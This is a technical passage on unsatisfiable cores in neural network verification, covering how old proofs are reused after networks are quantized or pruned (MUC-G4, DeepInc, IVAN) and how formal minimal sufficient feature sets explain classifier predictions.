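The two-line proof no longer works when the weights change, because an input that solves the new query may not solve the old one. Suppose compression changes the three-neuron network's output from $h_1 + h_2 + h_3$ to $1.6h_1 + h_2 + h_3$, with $y \ge 1.5$ as the bad output. The input $(1, -1)$ leaves neuron 3 inactive and now gives $y = 1.6$, so {3 inactive} is no longer a core. The path with all three neurons inactive still gives $y = 0$, so it remains contradictory.

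Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove how large a change an old proof can tolerate if only the last layer changes. For a single output and a single set of decisions, their bound comes down to

$$
\|\text{change in the output weights}\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{largest length of the last hidden layer's output}} ,
$$

where the margin is the distance between the bad outputs and the outputs that the test allows. With neuron 3 inactive, the relaxation gives $y \le 1$, so the margin is 0.5, and the vector $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ has length at most 1. Any change in the output weights of length less than 0.5 is therefore harmless. The change above has length 0.6. On the whole path, all three neurons output 0, so no change in the output weights can make it satisfiable.

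Minimizing a core has a drawback when the network changes, but not when the query is refined. Adding decisions to a core always gives another core, so a path stays contradictory whenever its minimal core does, and sometimes even when the core doesn't. A shorter core rules out more of the search space while it holds, but it is more likely to fail and leaves a larger region to search when it does. If {3 inactive} fails, the verifier has to reconsider every pattern in which neuron 3 is inactive, except those that other cores rule out, whereas if a whole path fails, it has to reopen only one leaf. A verifier could store both the core and the path, and fall back on the path when the core fails.

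### How MUC-G4 rechecks old cores

MUC-G4, which Li and Li published in June 2025, is built around minimal cores. It covers networks compressed by quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory (for example, from 1.24 to 1.2), or by pruning, which removes connections or entire neurons. Both change only the linear equations between layers in the encoding. MUC-G4 inserts the new weights and constants for a quantized network, and multiplies the weight of each removed connection by zero for a pruned one. A device that computes with integers may also round intermediate values, which this encoding doesn't model.

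MUC-G4 verifies the original network using Z3 to decide neuron phases and a linear-programming solver for the subproblems. It gives priority to splitting neurons whose input range is balanced around zero. Each time it finds an infeasible path, it immediately shrinks the path to a minimal core and skips any remaining path that contains that core. The run produces a list of cores, plus the counterexample and the unexplored paths if the answer is SAT.

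For the compressed network, it proceeds as follows.

1. If the original query was SAT, look for a counterexample along the old counterexample's path first.
2. Search the paths that the original run left unexplored, starting with those closest to the old counterexample.
3. Test each old core on the new network. If it still has no solution, skip everything that contains it.
4. If an old core now has a solution, search the branches that contain it.
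5. If no search finds a counterexample, answer UNSAT.

If the original query was UNSAT and every old core passes step 3, the compressed network needs no further search. Li and Li don't prove this, but *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for whole paths in a network with the same structure. At each split, an input makes the neuron either active or inactive, so every input to the new network follows some path to a leaf of the old tree. If every leaf is still infeasible, no input is a counterexample. The same reasoning applies to cores because every closed path, including those MUC-G4 skipped, contains at least one core.

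The argument holds only if each split neuron has a phase in the new network, but pruning may remove a split neuron. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and two neurons, $a$ and $b$, that both receive $x$. The output is $y = h_b - h_a$, which is always 0, and the bad output is $y \ge 0.4$. The triangle relaxation allows $h_b = 0.5$ and $h_a = 0$ at $x = 0$, so the verifier splits on $a$. Each phase of $a$ then determines the phase of $b$, and both leaves close. The cores are {$a$ inactive} and {$a$ active}.

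Pruning $a$ changes the output to $h_b$, which reaches 1, so the property fails. A verifier that discarded every core mentioning a missing neuron would have nothing left to test and would wrongly return UNSAT. The zero-weight encoding avoids this mistake because $a$ stays in the formula and still has a phase. If pruning removes only the connection from $a$ to the output, the decision that $a$ is active requires $x \ge 0$ and allows $y = 1$. That core fails its test, and the search finds the counterexample. If pruning removes the connection into $a$, the neuron receives a constant, so at least one of its phases remains possible and the core for that phase fails its test.

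A verifier that deletes the neuron from its formula can instead delete the neuron's decisions from the cores and test what remains. In the example, both cores become empty, so the verifier has to test the new network with no decisions. Shortening the cores is also sound, because a shortened core that passes the test rules out at least as much as the original.

So the argument still holds after pruning. Li and Li present structural changes as a weakness of earlier methods, which require the old and new networks to have the same structure. But the zero-weight encoding leaves the structure unchanged, so those methods could use it to handle pruning too.

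### What MUC-G4 gains

Li and Li tested quantization on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with two properties, and measured what share of the old cores were still cores of the compressed network. The share was 100% in 17.4% of cases, between 95% and 100% in 76.8%, and between 90% and 95% in 5.8%. These percentages fit 69 cases, not the 90 possible combinations of network and property. Most cores therefore remain cores after quantization, but the search can be skipped altogether only when all of them do, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the cases.

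The pruning experiment used eight small trained MNIST networks, ranging from two layers of 10 neurons to 12 layers of 15, and removed a fifth of their connections. Four images per network would make 32 queries, but the reported percentages fit a total of 36, not 32.

| Old cores that still hold | Share of cases | Cases, if there are 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 47.2% | 17 |
| 60% to 80% | 11.1% | 4 |
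| 40% to 60% | 13.9% | 5 |
| 20% to 40% | 11.1% | 4 |
| 0% to 20% | 16.7% | 6 |

Li and Li conclude that pruning preserves cores less well than quantization does. However, they tested quantization only on ACAS Xu and pruning only on MNIST, so the networks and properties could also explain the difference.

On average, MUC-G4 was 14.1 times as fast as the baseline on the quantized ACAS Xu networks and 9.2 times as fast on the pruned MNIST networks. It also settled 34.2% of the ACAS Xu queries that previously had no answer, and 19.0% of such queries on MNIST. It was no faster on some ACAS Xu queries, most of which were SAT, but lost little time on them. On three pruned networks it was much slower than the baseline, because the old cores couldn't guide the search.

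The baseline is Li and Li's own combination of a SAT solver and a linear-programming solver. They chose a plain solver so that the search strategies of an existing verifier wouldn't affect the comparison, and concede that the overall performance may be unsatisfactory. A method that avoids solving many slow linear programs might save much less time in a verifier with fast bound propagation. The averages also exclude queries on which both methods timed out. MUC-G4 receives the old cores as input, so its reported times probably don't include the time spent finding and shrinking them.

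The experiments don't show whether the cores need to be minimal, because Li and Li didn't run MUC-G4 with whole paths or with cores that were only partly shortened. This comparison would be particularly useful for the pruned networks, where many minimal cores failed but some of the longer sets might still have worked.

### Reusing the search tree instead

Two earlier methods reuse the old search tree without extracting cores. DeepInc, by Yang and colleagues, revisits every leaf that the original run closed. At each one, it recomputes the bounds for the new weights, uses a linear program to check whether the path is still infeasible, and resumes the search from there if it isn't. If the original query was SAT, DeepInc starts at the leaf with the old counterexample and then tries the unexplored leaves, nearest first.

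Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks, changing the weights at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%. Between 86% and 89% of the previously closed leaves closed again without further search, with no clear decline as the changes grew. Marabou took about twice as long as DeepInc in total. DeepInc was about 42 times as fast on SAT queries but only 1.6 times as fast on UNSAT queries, so reusing the location of the old counterexample helped far more than reusing the old contradictions. No query's answer changed, which favors both kinds of reuse.

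IVAN, by Ugare and colleagues, also starts from the leaves of the old tree, but first removes splits that did little to improve the bounds. When it removes a split, it keeps the subtree below one child and deletes the other. The paths in the remaining subtree lose one decision, much as a core does when the deletion filter drops one. But IVAN doesn't have to prove that the decision was unnecessary, because the smaller tree still covers every input and the verifier splits any leaf that doesn't close. IVAN also changes the rule for choosing new splits to favor neurons whose splits worked well on the original network.

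In a small example from the paper, verification takes nine bound computations from scratch, five when it starts from the old leaves, and three when it starts from the leaves of the pruned tree. On quantized MNIST and CIFAR classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the same verifier without reuse. In the best case, it cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28 and finished in 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. On ACAS Xu, where it used a verifier that splits inputs instead of neurons, it was 3.8 times as fast.

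IVAN's advantage shrinks as the changed network differs more from the original. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as the baseline on all five networks. When they changed the weights by 10%, it was slower than the baseline on four of the five.

IVAN can reuse its tree of splits without first checking that anything still holds, because a poor choice of splits can slow the search but can't make its result wrong. A core is a claim about the network, so the verifier has to test it after every change of weights. But a core that passes can prune the search whatever order the verifier splits in, whereas IVAN has to start from the old order. Nobody has compared MUC-G4 directly with IVAN or DeepInc, and the speed-ups are relative to different baselines, so comparing 14.1 with 2.4 gives little indication of which approach is better.

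Later work has extended both approaches. Olive, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (April 2025), reuses the same kind of tree as IVAN but first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. It estimates this likelihood from each node's depth and old bound. On 1,445 queries about quantized and pruned networks, Olive clearly beat IVAN when the property failed and did about as well when the property held, which fits the pattern DeepInc showed.

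*Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, from a project at POSTECH in South Korea, comes closer to MUC-G4. It describes a database of infeasible phase combinations that a verifier would load when it checks a similar network. The researchers consider the raw combinations too specific to be useful and want to reduce each one to the part that caused the contradiction. As of October 2025, they were still working on how to do this efficiently.

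## What a core explains to a person

Cores can inform people as well as verifiers. What a person learns from a core depends on which constraints the solver may remove. If it may remove any part of the query, the core shows which parts the proof needs. If it may remove only phase decisions, the core lists the neurons whose phases the proof needs. If the removable constraints fix each input feature at its current value, the core lists features whose values are enough to guarantee the network's answer. Most research on explaining networks with cores is about these feature sets.

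### Catching a property that holds on no inputs

An UNSAT result should mean that the network behaves well on all allowed inputs, but a verifier also returns UNSAT when there are no allowed inputs. Suppose an engineer requires an intruder to be at least 50,000 feet away, but elsewhere enters the sensor's maximum range as 18,000, using meters instead of feet. No distance satisfies both limits, so every property holds vacuously and the verifier will "prove" any of them.

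A core over the whole query can expose the mistake. If the core doesn't include the bad-output constraint, its input conditions contradict one another. If some input satisfied them all, running the network on it would give every neuron a value that fits the network's constraints. The core would then have a solution, but a core is unsatisfiable by definition. A minimal core without the bad-output constraint therefore contains only contradictory input conditions, here the two distance limits.

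A core that contains the bad output doesn't rule out a clash between the input conditions. If the network can't produce the bad output at any distance up to 18,000, then the upper limit, the network and the bad output also form a core, and a solver might return that one. The safe test is to check whether the input conditions alone have a solution. For linear conditions, this takes one small linear program. The core is still useful for locating the clash in a long list of conditions.

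A core can also leave out all the input conditions, which means the property holds for every possible input. For example, the output of Isac and colleagues' toy network is never negative, whatever the input. An engineer who expected the input conditions to matter should check whether the property is weaker than intended.

### Reading a list of neurons

On the three-neuron path, the core {3 inactive} is easy to interpret. It means $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, which is enough to keep $y$ below 1.5. Duong and colleagues proposed using NeuralSAT's cores for debugging.

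A list of neurons from a real network may mean nothing to a reader. The phase of a first-layer neuron is a single linear inequality on the inputs, but for an MNIST image that inequality has up to 784 terms. The phase of a deeper neuron also depends on the phases of earlier ones, so generally no single linear inequality describes it.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a phase core would describe the proof more than the network, because a verifier with a stronger test might prove the same property without any of the core's decisions. Rewriting a network the way the Relusplitter benchmark does can also change its phase cores without changing the function it computes. Phase cores are therefore more useful to people who build verifiers, who can use them to find where the bounds are too loose.

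### Which features settle the answer

Feature sets don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes and on the allowed inputs. Let $a$ be the input to explain. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if every allowed input that agrees with $a$ on $S$ gets the same class as $a$. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, after abduction, which in logic means reasoning from an observation back to conditions that would entail it.

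These sets are cores in the sense defined earlier. The background contains the network, the allowed ranges and the statement "the class changes", and each constraint $x_i = a_i$ is removable. If only the constraints for the features in $S$ are kept, a solution is an allowed input that agrees with $a$ on $S$ but gets a different class. There is no such input if and only if $S$ is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal cores, and the smallest sufficient sets are the smallest cores. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses this test in the deletion filter, which releases one feature at a time and uses a solver to check whether the class can now change.

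Take three inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the point $(1, 1, 1)$ and the network

$$
y = 2\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) + \max(0, x_3),
$$

with the class "yes" when $y \ge 2$. At this point $y = 4$, so the answer is "yes". Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees $y \ge 2$ by itself, and so does fixing $x_2 = x_3 = 1$. Fixing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ allows $y = 1$. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1} and {2, 3}. The deletion filter finds {2, 3} if it tries to release feature 1 first, and {1} if it starts with feature 2 or 3.

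Unlike phase cores, feature sets are still informative when the test is exact. If at least one allowed input gets a different class, the background has a solution, so the minimal sets are not empty. A verifier with a stronger test gets closer to these minimal sets.

### What would flip the answer

A reader may also want to know what could change the class. In the example, releasing feature 1 alone can't change it, and neither can releasing features 2 and 3 together, since $y$ stays at 2 or more. Releasing feature 1 with either 2 or 3 allows $y = 1$, so the minimal sets whose release can flip the class are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

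Each of these flip sets includes a feature from {1} and a feature from {2, 3}, with no redundant features. This is an example of hitting-set duality, which holds in general. Releasing a set $R$ can flip the class exactly when the features that stay fixed contain no minimal sufficient set, so $R$ must include at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the minimal flip sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. Conversely, a set is sufficient exactly when it includes a feature from every minimal flip set. The minimal flip sets are the minimal correction subsets introduced earlier.

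A feature can therefore flip the class by itself exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. In the example, no feature belongs to all of them. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a way to turn a flip set into a sufficient set by fixing every feature outside it and one inside it. For {1, 2}, this gives {1, 3} or {2, 3}. Both are sufficient, but {1, 3} isn't minimal.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the duality to find a smallest sufficient set. In the example, their algorithm could run as follows.

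1. Fix nothing. The solver finds the counterexample $(-1, -1, 1)$, which changes features 1 and 2. Every sufficient set must therefore contain 1 or 2.
2. Choose a smallest set that meets this requirement, say {2}. The solver finds $(-1, 1, -1)$, so every sufficient set must also contain 1 or 3.
3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is {1}. The solver finds no counterexample, so {1} is sufficient, and no smaller set could have met the requirements.

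They tried both methods on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On three of the datasets, the search for smallest sets didn't finish within the 30 minutes allowed. On the other nine, minimal sets contained 58% of the features on average, and smallest sets 53%. For hepatitis patients, for example, searching for a smallest set instead of a minimal one reduced the average size from 11.4 to 9.4 of 19 features, but increased the average time from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds.

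### From 20 neurons to 230,000

Images are harder because each pixel is a feature. Ignatiev and colleagues also explained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that tell two MNIST digits apart. Minimal sets contained 64% of the pixels on average, and they found no smallest set within an hour.

VeriX made two changes that later work has kept. It lets free pixels move only a limited distance from their current values, and it tries to release pixels in order, starting with those that least affect the network's confidence. On MNIST, this order gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. VeriX uses Marabou for its tests. Its successor, VeriX+, was introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) and releases pixels in batches by binary search. VeriX+ also has a slower variant, based on QuickXplain, that can find smaller sets.

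Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, run most tests on a reduced network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and add an interval that covers the error, so the reduced network's output range always contains the original network's output. A set that is sufficient for the reduced network is then sufficient for the original. If a test fails, they run its counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the pixel stays fixed. Otherwise they restore some neurons and try again. They start with 10% of the network and add another 10% each time.

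This cut the average time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets. For traffic signs, it fell from 6.5 to 2.8 hours per image. Given enough time, the method should return the same sets as the deletion filter on the full network. However, the proof that these sets are minimal assumes an exact final test. The verifier in the experiments overapproximates the possible outputs, so some removable pixels may remain.

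De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work between tests. The input region grows after each successful test, so old conflict clauses might no longer be valid, but old splits are still safe to reuse. Reusing them made the search about 1.7 times as fast on two datasets with a 100-neuron network, but didn't help on much larger networks. A faster search for counterexamples sped things up more. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous test and varies only the newly released pixels. With all their changes, the overall search was up to 16 times as fast as binary search alone.

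*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) releases many pixels at once. Bound propagation gives a linear bound on how far each wrong class can close the gap to the right one, so each pixel contributes to the bound separately. The method releases the pixels with the smallest contributions first, as long as the total stays within the margin for every wrong class. In the three-feature example, the margin is 2, and releasing features 1, 2 and 3 can reduce it by up to 2, 1 and 1 respectively. Starting with the smallest contributions releases features 2 and 3 and leaves {1}, the smallest sufficient set. After each batch, the method recomputes the bounds while limiting how many more pixels may vary, which tightens the bounds and often allows further releases.

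The table shows average results on MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1.

| Source | Neurons | How far a free pixel may move | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 15 or 20 | anywhere | 501 | 53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | 0.05 | 181 | 175 s |
| Bassan and colleagues | 1,400 | 0.01 | 204 | 100 s (limit) |
| De Palma and colleagues | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
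| De Palma and colleagues | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | up to 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 613 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 4,447 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 20 | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s |

The networks, ranges and computers differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The 20-neuron network of De Palma and colleagues needs only 71 fixed pixels, even though its free pixels can vary twice as much as VeriX's. They trained it with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, so it probably relies on fewer pixels.

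Methods that sample inputs are faster but don't prove that a set of features is sufficient, so they are a poor substitute if the reader needs a guarantee. Bassan and colleagues checked two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. At most 25% of the sets these methods produced were sufficient.

### What the final minimization adds

Boumazouza and colleagues first shrink a set using bound propagation alone. They then remove whatever else they can, using attacks that search for counterexamples and VeriX+ with its exact solver. They report how much more this last step removes.

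| Network | VeriX+ alone | Before the exact step | After the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

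On three of the four networks, the exact step removes less than one pixel on average. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it removes none and increases the time from 7 to 138 seconds. The step does provide evidence that the remaining pixels are necessary. On three networks, the set before this step is smaller than the minimal set from VeriX+, another case where a minimal core is larger than a non-minimal one. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the paper's sets are larger than those of VeriX+, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

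A stronger test matters more when the bounds are loose. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with plain bound propagation in VeriX, the average MNIST set grew from 181 to 331 pixels. For traffic signs, where pixel values could change only a tenth as much, the average set grew from 357 to 385.

The exact step is infeasible on larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues explained a residual network's predictions on CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels each. A single batch released about 5 pixels, and repeated batches released about 476 in roughly half an hour per image on a graphics processor. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, so nobody knows how many of the roughly 548 remaining pixels are necessary.

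De Palma and colleagues had the same difficulty with a convolutional network of up to 24,600 ReLUs. The usual procedure keeps a pixel fixed when its test times out. On ten MNIST images, it left an average of 248 pixels fixed after 45 minutes, all because their tests had timed out, so none had been proved necessary.

Their alternative puts such a pixel in an "unknown" group and lets it vary in later tests, which enlarges the input region and makes counterexamples easier to find. The new sets had 255 pixels, 160 of them with a counterexample, and took 10 minutes. Fixing both the unknown pixels and those with counterexamples still guarantees the class. But a counterexample for one pixel may also change unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is necessary when the unknown pixels stay fixed. In a nine-feature example from the paper, one feature joins the set with a counterexample even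 though the usual procedure had safely released it.

### Which of many sets to show

One prediction can have a huge number of minimal sets, and a reader normally sees only one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives an example with two minimal explanations. The choice can look arbitrary because it depends on the order in which pixels are released. When Ignatiev and colleagues released pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the remaining set covered the bottom of the image. Starting far from the center left quite a different set. The order can also greatly change the set's size. On a 20-neuron traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues got an average of 352 pixels with their own order and 737 with VeriX's.

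This limits what a reader may conclude from any one set, though each set is still correct. In the three-feature example, the set {1} guarantees the answer "yes", but features 2 and 3 aren't irrelevant, because together they guarantee the same answer without feature 1. A feature is irrelevant only if it appears in no minimal set. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest listing several sets, or letting users state which features they would prefer to see. Flip sets help too, because they show which features would have to change together.

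### How far the free features may vary

Whether a set is sufficient also depends on the range of the free features. Suppose the features in the example may drop from 1 by at most $d$.

| $d$ | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| 0.7 | {1} and {2, 3} |

At $d = 0.5$, the output can't fall below 2, so the class is safe with no features fixed and the explanation is empty. At $d = 0.6$, fixing any one feature is enough to guarantee the class. VeriX also finds an empty explanation for an image of a 0 when pixels may change by 1%. At the other extreme, Elsaleh and colleagues let free features take any value in the feature-set experiment described earlier, which helps explain why about 844 features remained fixed.

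A set is therefore incomplete without its range. A set that is sufficient for one range is also sufficient for any smaller one, for the same reason that a core stays unsatisfiable when the query is refined, but it may no longer be minimal. Wu and colleagues repeat the computation for several ranges and color each pixel by the largest range at which it was free. They also advise choosing a range that keeps counterexamples close to real data, since a guarantee that covers images no camera would produce can require many extra pixels.

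### Whether anyone can read the result

Even with a sensible range, a set of a few hundred pixels is hard to interpret. On the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested, the MNIST sets cover more than half the image. They concede that such a set is too coarse to be informative and suggest looking first at the pixels with counterexamples. In one of their images, these pixels point to a recognizable change from one digit to another.

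VeriX also stores a counterexample for each pixel that it proves necessary. For an image of a 1, the counterexamples show which pixels keep the network from classifying it as an 8, 5 or 2. They also explain why the sets include so much black background. Classifying an image as a 2 depends on certain pixels being dark, since white ones there could make the digit a 0 or a 3. The explanation accurately reflects what the classification depends on, though it may seem odd to a reader who expects it to trace the digit's outline.

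These sets are easier to read for tabular data than for images. In the experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues, a network predicted the party of members of Congress from 16 votes, and the sets explaining its predictions contained fewer than five votes on average, few enough for anyone to read. For images, there is little evidence that the sets help people. Researchers measure size, computation time and sufficiency, and judge readability from a few example pictures, but they don't test whether people can predict the network's behavior better after seeing a set.
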